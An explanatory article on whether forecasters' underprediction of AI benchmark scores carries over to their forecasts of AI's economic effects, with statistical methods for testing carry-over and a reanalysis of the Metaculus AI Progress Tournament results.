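# Whether forecasters' errors on AI benchmark questions predict their errors on economic questions

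## The two kinds of question and the inference from one to the other

Several forecasting tournaments and expert panels have asked the same participants for numerical forecasts on two kinds of question about artificial intelligence (AI). A benchmark question concerns the score that AI systems will reach on a fixed test, such as a set of mathematics problems, by a given date. An economic question concerns money, output, work or adoption, such as how much AI companies will earn, how fast gross domestic product (GDP) will grow, or in what share of working hours people will use AI.

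Forecasters have often underestimated AI benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports, for instance, that participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought AI systems were unlikely to reach the scores they later reached. Some people conclude that forecasters must also be underpredicting AI's economic effects, and that AI that transforms the economy is therefore closer or more likely than their forecasts imply.

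That inference needs two premises. The first is that forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores. The second is that they did so because of something they would bring to any question about AI, such as a general caution about the subject. Without the second premise, the benchmark record gives no reason to expect the same error in forecasts of GDP.

Similar reasoning appears in the forecasting literature, usually with a warning. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland uses a group's record of forecasting benchmark scores to judge how credible its date for human-level machine intelligence is, but calls this inference naive. The Forecasting Research Institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it looks forward to learning which panelists were most accurate on questions like one about a hard programming test, and then seeing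 what they believe about other topics. Whether those other beliefs deserve extra weight depends on how well a person's accuracy on one kind of question predicts their accuracy on another.

### Two explanations for the same error

Suppose one forecaster predicts that AI systems will score 30% on a test, another predicts 50%, and the systems score 60%. Both forecasts were too low, and the first was further off.

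If the errors come from forecaster bias, the same bias should make the two people's economic forecasts too low as well, and the one who said 30% should usually be further below the truth than the one who said 50%. A forecaster who overpredicted the score should tend to overpredict the economic effects. It would then make sense to correct an economic forecast even before any economic question resolves, because the benchmark errors already show which way to correct it.

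The rival hypothesis is question-type bias, meaning that nearly all forecasters err in the same direction on benchmark questions because of something about benchmarks. If so, those errors don't indicate the direction of errors on economic questions. Forecasts of GDP growth might be too low, too high or about right, and finding out would require economic questions that have resolved.

Both hypotheses have a plausible mechanism. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet perform. On this argument, a forecaster who only extrapolates progress on tasks AI can already do will badly underestimate both the pace of progress and its impact. This habit could distort both kinds of forecast. By contrast, *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic*, a LessWrong post, suggests that researchers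 may have built benchmarks as cheap and fairly simple substitutes for real work, when they did not think AI systems could do economically useful tasks. AI could quickly master such tests while the work they represent changed little.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do with a forecast of how the technology will spread through the economy. This is another reason to doubt the inference, because an error on a benchmark question is evidence about the first forecast at most. Someone can underestimate test scores and also overestimate how fast firms will reorganise around a new tool, and the two errors may cancel in the GDP forecast.

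Both hypotheses can be partly true, and errors in the same direction on both kinds of question do not by themselves decide between them. If a group underpredicts both benchmark scores and, say, company revenue, the cause could be forecaster bias or two separate question-type biases that happen to have the same direction. With only two kinds of question, that coincidence would not be surprising. Statistical tests can help by checking whether the individuals who were lowest on one kind were also lowest on the other.

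### What the questions look like and how they resolve

A forecasting question resolves when someone applies its stated rules to the known outcome. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, tries to write each question so that everyone understands in advance which outcomes will count.

A typical benchmark question concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares such problems to those a doctoral student might spend several days on. In the prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, traders bet on which range, such as 40–45% or 45–50%, would contain the best score by any eligible AI system as of that date. Under the market's rules, the final figure comes from the forecasting survey run by AI Digest, and a score exactly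 on the boundary between two ranges counts towards the higher one.

For an economic question, take the one on growth that Karger and colleagues put to economists, AI specialists and others. They asked for the annualised change in the real GDP of the United States, meaning GDP after inflation, between the beginning of 2025 and the beginning of 2030. Official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis will resolve it, by the formula

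annualised change = (real GDP in 2030 ÷ real GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1.

The fifth root turns total growth over five years into the constant yearly rate that would produce it. In the two-year example that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, growth of 2.5% in the first year and 2.9% in the second comes to 5.47% in total, or about 2.70% a year.

Economic questions can be harder to resolve cleanly than benchmark questions, because the quantity is often an estimate. Karger and colleagues also asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist at the beginning of 2030. A future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis is to supply the answer. The study's estimate for late 2024 ranged from 1.3% to 5.4%. When Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about work hours, they showed it a starting value of 2% from an early version of the study, but a later version implied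 a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who expected the share to triple would have answered 6% from the old figure and about 12% from the new one. The difference would look like an error about AI, even though the panelist's view of AI was the same in both cases.

Most panels ask for a median forecast, the value that a person thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. Some also ask for other percentiles, such as the 25th, which the forecaster thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. The group's forecast is usually the median of the individual medians. If five people answer 10, 14, 16, 25 and 60, the group forecast is 16. The mean would be 25, because the one high answer pulls it up. The spread of answers across a group measures disagreement, and it can be narrow even when every member is very unsure.

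### Three sorts of economic question

Discussions of forecasters' economic record tend to run together questions about quite different things.

Some questions concern money that people spend on AI or that AI companies earn. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), for example, asked for the three developers' combined annualised revenues (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at the end of 2025. Such revenue can grow enormously without noticeably changing national statistics. OpenAI's was about $10 billion a year in June 2025, when US GDP was roughly $30 trillion, so a tenfold rise would have brought it to about a third of one per cent of GDP. Even that overstates the direct contribution, since GDP counts value added and AI companies pay other firms for much of what they use. The indirect effect on customers' own output could be far larger,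 but a revenue question does not measure it. Questions about adoption, like the one on work hours, have a similar limit because they measure use, which need not raise output.

A second sort covers general indicators of the technology sector. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) groups some questions as "economic indicators" and gives as examples the stock-market value of certain technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500 share index. AI affects these numbers, but so do interest rates and lines of business that have little to do with AI. A share price is also partly a forecast, because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn later. It can therefore rise well before AI has any economic effect, and fall while that effect is growing.

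The remaining questions are about economy-wide outcomes: GDP growth, productivity, unemployment, and the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Only these outcomes measure economic transformation, which is by definition a change in what the whole economy produces or in how much people work. But they are imperfect measures of AI's effects. A recession can make a growth forecast too high even if the forecaster understood AI perfectly, and an ageing population lowers participation regardless of AI.

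These are also the slowest questions to resolve. The five-year growth question runs to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute also lists 2030 for its tournament question on labour force participation in OECD countries. Evidence about forecasters' economic errors therefore comes disproportionately from questions about revenue, spending and share prices. Underpredicting AI revenue is an error, but it cannot be treated as an underprediction of GDP growth.

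### Superforecasters and domain experts

Superforecasters, one of two groups that recur in these studies, are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. According to Karger and colleagues, people usually qualify by placing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or by forecasting very accurately on the public platform Good Judgment Open. Most qualified through the tournament. Earlier research found that their advantage on geopolitical questions persisted over several years, but the skill may not extend to AI benchmarks or to growth rates decades ahead.

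Domain experts are participants with professional knowledge of the field a question is about, so the same person can be a domain expert on one question and not on another. Murphy and colleagues' panel of 339 experts includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. A computer scientist on that panel is a domain expert on FrontierMath but usually an interested amateur on GDP, and the reverse is true of an economist. This matters because the inference may use people's errors in a field they know to predict their errors in one they don't, or the reverse. If computer scientists misjudge benchmarks, it is far from obvious that economists' growth forecasts need correcting as a result.

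### Direction of error and accuracy

The inference is about the direction of errors, which most scores for forecasters leave out. Suppose one forecaster predicts that AI systems will get 40% on a test, another predicts 80%, and the result is 60%. Both missed by 20 points, so a score based on the size of the miss ranks them equal. Their signed errors (forecast minus outcome) are −20 and +20. The first underpredicted and the second overpredicted, so correcting their next forecasts would mean raising the first forecaster's and lowering the second's. A group split evenly between these two kinds of forecaster would have an average miss of 20 points but an average signed error of zero.

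A group that forecasts AI poorly does not necessarily underestimate AI progress. A group can also be fairly accurate and still err slightly but consistently in one direction. Prieto therefore analysed bias and accuracy separately.

Raw signed errors are awkward to compare across questions, since 20 points on a test and $20 billion of revenue have no common unit. The outcome percentile avoids this problem. It is the probability that the forecaster gave to values below the one that occurred.

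For example, when the revenue question on Metaculus closed in February 2025, the combined forecast of nine people put a 25% probability on revenues below $13.8 billion, 50% on revenues below $18.2 billion and 75% on revenues below $26.2 billion. If the three companies' revenues had come to exactly $26.2 billion, the outcome percentile would have been 75%, meaning the forecasters had predicted too low. Revenues of $13.8 billion would have given 25%, meaning they had predicted too high. A mathematics score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast would also get 75%, so errors on the two questions can be compared.

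The measure also accounts for confidence. Two people might both give a median of 50 for a test score, with one nearly certain of it and the other allowing for anything from 20 to 80. An outcome of 58 would then fall near the top of the first person's distribution but only a little above the middle of the second's.

The percentiles are comparable across questions only if higher values always stand for more progress or more impact. On some benchmarks, lower scores are better. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Prieto reversed the coding of such questions so that a high percentile always meant that forecasters had been too pessimistic. Economic questions sometimes require a judgement about which direction represents more impact. If AI displaces workers, it lowers labour force participation, so a participation forecast that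 proves too high would count as underprediction of AI's impact, provided that AI caused the lower participation.

A single outcome percentile shows very little, because even an unbiased forecaster's percentile will be above 50% on half of all questions. Over many independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The percentiles of a forecaster who habitually underpredicts would cluster towards the upper end.

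## How to measure whether errors carry over

Analysts can test for carry-over in three ways. The direction test checks whether a group's average signed error on benchmark questions has the same sign as its average on economic questions. The ranking test checks whether the individuals who underpredicted benchmark scores most also underpredicted economic outcomes most. The repeat test checks whether the average error on one kind of question in one round of forecasting predicts the average error on the same kind in the next round.

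A group can pass the direction test and fail the ranking test, or the reverse. The table gives the errors of eight invented forecasters as percentages of the outcome, with negative numbers for underpredictions.

| Group | Forecaster | Benchmark error | Economic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | −30 | −10 |
| A | Ben | −25 | −20 |
| A | Carla | −15 | −20 |
| A | Dev | −10 | −10 |
| A | *Average* | *−20* | *−15* |
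| B | Emil | −30 | +5 |
| B | Farah | −25 | +10 |
| B | Goran | −15 | +20 |
| B | Hana | −10 | +25 |
| B | *Average* | *−20* | *+15* |

Group A underpredicted on both kinds of question, but the correlation between its two columns is zero. Ana made the lowest benchmark forecasts and Dev the highest, yet they missed by the same amount on the economy. Group B fails the direction test because it underpredicted benchmarks and overpredicted the economy, but the correlation between its columns is 1.

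Someone who knew only Group B's benchmark errors and raised its four economic forecasts to compensate would make all of them worse. They could correctly infer from the benchmark errors that Emil's economic forecast was lower than Hana's, but not that both were too high. The claim that forecasters underpredict AI's economic effects is about direction, so a ranking result alone cannot establish it.

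Evidence about accuracy can't show whether forecasters err in the same direction on AI benchmark questions and economic questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events. Forecasting skill evidently extends across subjects, but a skilled forecaster could still overestimate on one subject and underestimate on another.

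### A model of one error

A simple model splits each signed error into four parts:

signed error = question-type bias + forecaster bias + shared shock + noise

The error of person i on question j of type k is e_ij = b_k + f_i + s_j + n_ij.

The question-type bias, b, is the same for every forecaster and every question of a given type. If people generally think tests are harder for AI than they are, b is negative for benchmark questions. The forecaster bias, f, is specific to one person and applies to both types. The shock, s, is specific to one question and comes from something nobody foresaw, such as a developer releasing a much stronger model a week before the deadline or losing its largest customer. The shock shifts everyone's error on that question by the same amount, and over many independent questions it averages to zero. Noise, n, is the remaining error, from causes such as a hurried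 guess or a misread question.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction, between bias and noise, and illustrates it with coin tosses. The chance of two heads from a fair coin is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% every round, which is bias. Another forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first of the two, and so says 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. These forecasts average 25%, but they vary with an irrelevant toss, which is noise. According to the paper, separating bias from noise is difficult and perhaps impossible with forecasts of a single event, but possible with forecasts of many events.

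Adding 5 to every person's f and subtracting 5 from both values of b leaves every error unchanged. The data can therefore show how people differ and how the two question-type biases differ, but no amount of data can show whether the whole group's tendency to err in one direction is forecaster bias or question-type bias.

### Why more forecasters do not make up for few questions

Suppose N people each answer the same Q questions of one type. Their average error estimates the group's lean on that type, but with some uncertainty, because it also contains N personal leans, Q shocks and N × Q pieces of noise. If all of these are independent, the variance of the average is

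σ_f²/N + σ_s²/Q + σ_n²/(NQ)

where σ_f, σ_s and σ_n are the standard deviations of forecaster bias, shocks and noise. The number of people does not appear in the middle term, so recruiting more of them leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the standard deviations are 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the outcome, and 400 people answer one question about AI companies' revenue, such as the one on three developers' combined revenues at the end of 2025. The variance is 0.25 + 225 + 1, so the standard error is about 15 points. If 16 people instead answer 25 independent questions each, also giving 400 answers, the variance is 6.25 + 9 + 1 and the standard error is about 4 points.

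The correct standard error for the revenue question is 15 points, so a single surprise could easily produce an average error of −12. Treating the 400 answers as independent would give a standard error of only 1.1 points, which would make the same average error look like overwhelming evidence that forecasters tend to underpredict.

### Noise in the ranking test

Shared shocks do not affect the ranking test if everyone answers the same questions, because a shock moves all the errors on a question equally. The outcomes do not matter either, since subtracting the same number from everyone's forecast does not change a correlation. An analyst can therefore run the test before any question resolves, by checking whether people with low benchmark forecasts also gave low economic ones. For the same reason, a positive result shows only that some people expect more from AI than others do on both kinds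 of question, not who is right.

The outcome does matter if people choose which questions to answer, as volunteers on Metaculus do. Someone who happened to pick questions with unexpectedly high outcomes will look like a habitual underpredictor. The outcome also matters for accuracy scores, since an unexpectedly high one makes people who guessed high look more skilled than they are. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* treats this luck as additional measurement error, and finds that comparing people with the group's forecast identifies skilled forecasters more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes.

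Noise is the larger problem for the ranking test. Let each person now have two leans, one for benchmark questions and one for economic questions. The test is meant to estimate the correlation between these leans, but the analyst sees only average errors, which contain noise as well. The reliability of those averages is the share of their variance between people that comes from the leans:

reliability = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_n²/Q)

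With the standard deviations used above, reliability is 0.2 for one question, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. The correlation that the analyst observes is then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(benchmark reliability × economic reliability)

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. Independent noise increases both standard deviations but doesn't change the covariance, so it shrinks the correlation.

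Suppose a survey has sixteen benchmark questions with a combined reliability of 0.8 and one revenue question with a reliability of 0.2. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is 0.4, so even if people's leans on the two topics were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be 0.4. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2, which many readers would take for a weak relationship.

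Dividing by 0.4 reverses the shrinkage, but it also magnifies sampling error. In a survey of 100 people, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1. An observed correlation of 0.05 would become about 0.13 after the correction, with a standard error of 0.25. This estimate would be consistent with both no carry-over and a true correlation of 0.6.

Accuracy scores from real surveys can be quite unreliable. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gave 1,147 people sets of six questions on various topics. When participants assigned probabilities to fixed ranges, the reliability of their accuracy scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.56. When they named the values at fixed percentiles, such as the 25th and the 75th, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. If both sets of questions had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 would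 appear as 0.42, and at a reliability of 0.2 it would appear as 0.12. Signed errors may be more or less reliable than accuracy scores, but the question format could determine whether a ranking test detects a correlation.

Noise can also inflate the correlation if it is not independent across the two kinds of question. A forecaster who answers both in one sitting may give low figures throughout because of a passing gloomy mood, and the two sets of errors will then agree for that reason.

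### Putting errors on a common scale

A test score cannot exceed 100%, a young company's revenue can grow tenfold, and a GDP growth rate usually moves by a few percentage points at most. Averaging raw errors across such questions makes the result depend mostly on the questions with the largest numbers. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* reports that when a competition used squared errors to compare forecasting methods on 1,001 data series, five series dominated the rankings and the other 996 had little effect.

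The outcome percentile, which is the probability a forecaster gave to values below the true one, has no units. Two other measures also have none. The first is the share of the actual change that forecasters predicted, (forecast − starting value) ÷ (outcome − starting value). The second is the log ratio, the natural logarithm of forecast ÷ outcome. The invented forecasts below are all too low.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Share of change predicted | Log ratio |
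|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% | −0.41 |
| Company revenue | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | 50% | −0.41 |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 40% | −0.13 |

The growth forecast is the worst of the three by share of change but easily the best by log ratio.

The share of change is easy to interpret. Subtracting it from 100% gives the forecaster's error relative to that of someone who expected no change. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) also uses this relative error to compare methods across series. But the measure becomes erratic when the actual change is small, which is common for GDP growth. If growth went from 2.0% to 2.1% and the forecast was 2.3%, the forecaster would have predicted 300% of the change, despite missing by only 0.2 percentage points.

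Log ratios suit quantities that grow multiplicatively, such as revenue. A forecast of half the outcome gives −0.69 and a forecast of double the outcome gives +0.69, whereas the percentage errors are −50% and +100%. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that choosing between methods by their average absolute percentage error systematically favours methods that predict too low. This bias would be a problem in a study of underprediction, and the log ratio avoids it.

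Log ratios work badly for growth rates, however, because a rate can be zero or negative and then has no logarithm. An analyst can convert growth into the level of GDP, but this changes the size of the error. Over five years, the growth error in the table gives a log ratio of −0.015 for the level of GDP, about a ninth of the log ratio for the growth rate. Log ratios can also understate errors in test scores near the ceiling. A forecast of 90% when the result is 99% gives a log ratio of only −0.10, even though it implied ten times as many wrong answers as occurred.

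Outcome percentiles work for all three questions, but they also reflect confidence, so an equally large miss will look more extreme on whichever kind of question forecasters are surer about. Percentiles also bunch together at the top, because an outcome slightly above a forecaster's whole range gets about the same percentile as one ten times higher. Many surveys record only a median, which shows whether the percentile was above 50% but not how far above.

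For a quantity that rose, whether a forecast was too low doesn't depend on which of the three measures is used, but the size of the error does. A finding that forecasters underpredicted both revenue and test scores is therefore more robust than a finding that they underpredicted revenue more than test scores.

### Questions that move together

Twenty-five questions count as twenty-five only if their shocks are independent. Tournaments often ask about the same series at several dates, for example the best score on one test this June, next January and the January after. A breakthrough in May raises all three outcomes. If every pair of shocks has a correlation of ρ, then Q questions reduce the uncertainty from shocks only as much as

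Q / (1 + (Q − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. Twelve questions with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8, and no number of such questions would be worth more than 2. An analyst can limit the problem by averaging the errors within each series and counting the series once.

Different series can also move together. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 yes-or-no questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. The community's median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have a probability of about 2.5%. Dillon warns that they probably were not independent, because faster or slower AI progress would affect many of them at once. That would make the true probability higher and the evidence of overprediction weaker.

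Economic questions have the same weakness, since a recession would push GDP, employment and share prices down together. Some shocks affect both kinds of question. An unexpectedly capable model might raise both benchmark scores and its developer's revenue within a few months, and forecasters would then pass the direction test for that year because of a single event.

The repeat test helps distinguish a stable bias from shocks, because the bias persists from one round to the next while the shocks change. Convincing evidence takes several rounds, since even with no bias, two independent rounds will err in the same direction half the time, and four will do so one time in eight. The rounds also must not overlap, because forecasts made before the previous round's outcomes were known can be wrong because of the same surprise.

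A bias may also fail to persist. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2020) find that survey forecasts of GDP growth and inflation swing widely between optimism and pessimism, so growth forecasts that were too low in one period are weak evidence that the next period's will be too low. Forecasters might also learn from their mistakes, in which case a real bias would fail the repeat test, but there is little evidence that they do. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares people's first 50 predictions with their last 50 and finds no improvement in accuracy or overconfidence, although the later questions may have been harder.

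### Questions that resolve early

Some questions resolve on a fixed date, such as those on GDP in a given year. Others resolve whenever an event happens, such as an AI system first winning a particular contest. If 100 such events each have a 10% chance of happening within ten years, perhaps two will have happened after two years, and the other 98 questions will still be open. Someone who scores only the resolved questions will see two events that occurred despite forecasters thinking them unlikely, even though every forecast was correct.

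Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrates the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows each one's exact probability. At every point before the last deadline, the forecaster's predictions appear too low. Among 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, Lehmann found 35 (1.7%) with deadlines still in the future. Including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts. Analysts can avoid this bias by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. It is better still for forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that analysts can score the years that have passed.

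Dillon's data show that the first AI questions to resolve can be misleading. Of 41 Metaculus questions asking when something would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, which looks like strong underprediction. Dillon therefore checked how many of all 41 the community had expected to resolve by then. The community had given 11 at least a 25% chance, and even the lowest probabilities consistent with Dillon's groupings imply that between five and six of those 11 should have happened, but only four had. The sample is tiny, but the apparent underprediction disappears in this check.

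This selection can create a false difference between the two kinds of question. Capability questions often ask when AI will first do something, while most economic questions have fixed dates, so early resolutions exaggerate underprediction only on capability questions. For example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked in which year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a question that could resolve by 2025 only because AI had succeeded by then. The Forecasting Research Institute averaged the results for this question with those for questions about three tests, and reported that superforecasters had given the observed outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Without the Olympiad question, the averages rise to 12.2% and 30.0%, so AI's progress still surprised both groups.

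## The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament: opposite leans on benchmarks and on economic indicators

The earliest direct comparison of the two kinds of error comes from a prize tournament on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned the tournament's 111 questions about AI progress in 2019. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto published an analysis of the forecasts on those 69 in July.

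Prieto scored the "Metaculus prediction" as it stood when each question closed. Metaculus produces this forecast by giving more weight to people with better records, then making the combined forecast more extreme to offset common human biases. There is only one such forecast per question, so the data allow a direction test but not a ranking test. The number of forecasters also varied, from 26 on one question to 100 on another.

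The questions fall into four categories: benchmarks, economic indicators, computing power (such as the performance of the world's largest supercomputers), and the number of papers researchers would post in various subfields of AI. The table gives mean outcome percentiles calculated from Prieto's published data. Higher values mean more underprediction.

| Category | Questions | Mean outcome percentile | 95% interval |
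|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63% | 52–74% |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37% | 21–54% |
| Computing power | 10 | 24% | 8–40% |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23% | 13–32% |
| *All questions* | *69* | *44%* | *36–51%* |

Forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted computing power and paper counts. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high on average, but the interval includes 50%, which is consistent with no bias. Across all 69 questions, overpredictions and underpredictions largely cancelled out, and Prieto found no evidence of bias.

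The evidence for a difference between benchmark and economic questions is stronger than the evidence for a lean on economic questions alone. The two means differ by 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 45 for the difference if all the questions are independent. Prieto noted that the intervals for the two groups overlap by about two points, but a small overlap is compatible with a real difference.

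In this tournament, raising the economic forecasts to correct for the errors seen on the benchmark questions would have made seven of the ten worse, because those seven were already too high.

The same crowd that underestimated benchmark scores overestimated how many AI papers would be published, which is further evidence that it was not cautious about AI in general. For the year to January 2022, the median forecast was 9,582 new papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and the actual number was 8,066. Forecasters had expected exponential growth to continue.

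### Why the benchmark forecasts missed

COCO tests how well AI systems locate and label objects in photographs. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the best score on it as of three dates.

| Date | Median forecast | Result | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 97% |
| 14 January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 93% |
| 14 February 2023 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 78% |

For the first date, half of the forecast's probability lay between 57.3 and 57.6, implying almost no change from the record at the time. The simple median of the participants' forecasts was nearly the same, at 57.5, according to Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO* (2020). Forecasting closed in February 2021, and about a month later a new paper beat the record. The forecast was only 1.3 points too low, but it was so narrow that the outcome fell at its 97th percentile.

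The new score was in line with several years of steady improvement. Forecasters had anchored on the latest record, and the longer a question stayed open without a new result, the closer their forecasts moved to that record. The same thing happened on PASCAL-Context, which tests how well models divide pictures into labelled regions.

Other benchmark forecasts were too high because the best scores stopped improving. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the best score was 90.94 at all three dates. The median forecasts were 90.74, 91.05 and 91.85, so that score fell at the 88th, 35th and 11th percentiles of the forecasts. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the best eligible score stayed at 43,791, while the median forecast for February 2023 was almost 1.5 million.

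A benchmark score can stop rising because AI systems have reached their limit or because researchers have lost interest in the test. In a 2021 analysis of Metaculus questions, Dillon mentions cases in which performance improved less than expected because apparently nobody had tried. A forecast of a benchmark score is therefore partly a forecast of how much effort researchers will put into the test. A forecaster could misjudge that effort while being right about AI's abilities, and the error would have no obvious bearing on a forecast of GDP.

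### What the economic questions measured

Three of the ten economic questions asked what percentage of US GDP would come from software and information services.

| Quarter | Median forecast | Result | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021 | 3.04% | 3.09% | 64% |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3.17% | 3.22% | 61% |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 3.29% | 3.13% | 19% |

The first two forecasts were slightly low and the third was too high. US GDP was about $26 trillion a year in late 2022, so the third error corresponds to roughly $40 billion of annual output. Companies selling generative AI had far less revenue than that at the time, so even predicting their revenue perfectly would hardly have changed the third forecast.

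The largest economic errors were about share prices. When forecasting closed in April 2021, Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $1.46 trillion. Metaculus' *What will Alphabet Inc.'s market capitalisation be* (2021) gives a median forecast of $1.85 trillion and a result of $1.05 trillion, which is at the 1st percentile in Prieto's data. Forecasters also overestimated the price of IGM, an investment fund that holds technology shares. Their median forecast for February 2023 was $461 and the outcome was $281, at the 4th percentile. An earlier forecast of $387 for June 2021 was close to the outcome of $393.

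The stock market slump of 2022 came between those dates and hurt both forecasts, so the two errors are closer to one observation than two. Forecasters would have needed to foresee the slump to avoid these errors, and understanding AI better would not have been enough.

Of the other five questions, two were about the weight of technology and communications companies in the S&P 500, one was about US production of semiconductors and related goods, and one was the June 2021 question about IGM. The fifth was about how much the degree of automation in selected US professions would change by January 2022, and it came closest of the ten to measuring AI's effect on work. The median forecast was a rise of 1.75 points, and the actual rise was 1.31. The middle half of the forecast ran from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 4.46, which is too wide to learn much from.

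These questions covered the technology sector, but not AI companies' revenue, the use of AI at work, productivity or the growth of the whole economy. The last ones resolved in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most of today's generative AI revenue existed. Prieto also described the period before ChatGPT and GPT-4 as qualitatively different from the one that followed.

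Similar doubts apply to computing power and paper counts. Prieto observed that the supercomputers in the tournament's questions mostly run numerical simulations, and that some of the fastest lack the graphics chips that developers use to train AI. Paper counts over six months may depend more on when conferences take place than on how fast a field is growing.

The worst misses on computing power were on two questions about graphics chips, in which forecasters predicted how many points on a standard graphics test a buyer would get per dollar. For June 2021 the participants' median was 63.9 and the result was 40.8, according to Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*. For January 2022 the forecast was about 69 and the result was 23.2, about a third of the forecast. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven up chip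 prices, and the result for the next date in the series was 80.1. Without these two questions, the mean percentile for computing power rises from 24% to 30%, which still indicates overprediction.

### How firm the difference is

Prieto's overall finding depends on how a few questions are treated, including three benchmark questions whose outcomes were exactly the lowest value allowed. Two were about Montezuma's Revenge and one was about WikiSQL, a test of turning ordinary questions into database queries. Their outcome percentile is 0% even if the forecast was concentrated right beside the correct value, because forecasters could not put any probability lower. Prieto calls such a figure "slightly fake" in the notes. Leaving out these three questions strengthens the benchmark lean, raising the mean outcome percentile to 69%.

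However, two other benchmark questions have the opposite problem. For June 2021, the best scores on WikiSQL and on WikiText-103, a test of predicting text, were slightly worse than three-quarters of the forecast distribution, but the data record both outcomes at the 50th percentile. If these two also count as 0%, the benchmark mean falls to 60% and its interval includes 50%.

| Version of the data | Benchmark mean (95% interval) | Economic mean (95% interval) |
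|---|---|---|
| All questions as recorded | 63% (52–74%) | 37% (21–54%) |
| Without the three edge-of-range questions | 69% (60–79%) | unchanged |
| With two more outcomes counted as 0% | 60% (47–72%) | unchanged |
| Without the two share-price questions for 2023 | unchanged | 46% (33–59%) |
| Each series averaged and counted once | 62% (45–79%) | 34% (16–52%) |

Removing the two share-price forecasts affected by the slump brings the economic mean close to 50%. The gap from the benchmark mean shrinks to 17 points, with an interval of about 1 to 33. The remaining economic forecasts show little sign of overprediction and no sign of underprediction.

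The last row averages the questions within each series. The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 series, because most tests appear at two or three dates, and the ten economic questions cover six. Averaging barely changes the means but widens the benchmark interval enough to include 50%. The gap of 28 points remains, with an interval of about 6 to 50. Even this calculation somewhat overstates how independent the series are, since seven of the 13 benchmark series involve images and progress in one could easily help another.

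The records also contain minor errors. For one index of object-detection scores in January 2022, Prieto's data give an outcome of 125.77, but Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2021) gives 124.32. On Cityscapes, a test involving street scenes, the June 2021 outcome and the starting record do not match a public database of results. The forecast stayed below that database's record the whole time the question was open, but part of this apparent underprediction may come from confusion about what the question was counting. Neither problem changes the averages much.

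Sorting the questions by when they came due matters more.

| Due | Benchmark questions | Benchmark mean | Economic questions | Economic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2021 | 11 | 77% | 4 | 52% |
| July 2021 to January 2022 | 10 | 65% | 3 | 47% |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 11 | 47% | 3 | 8% |

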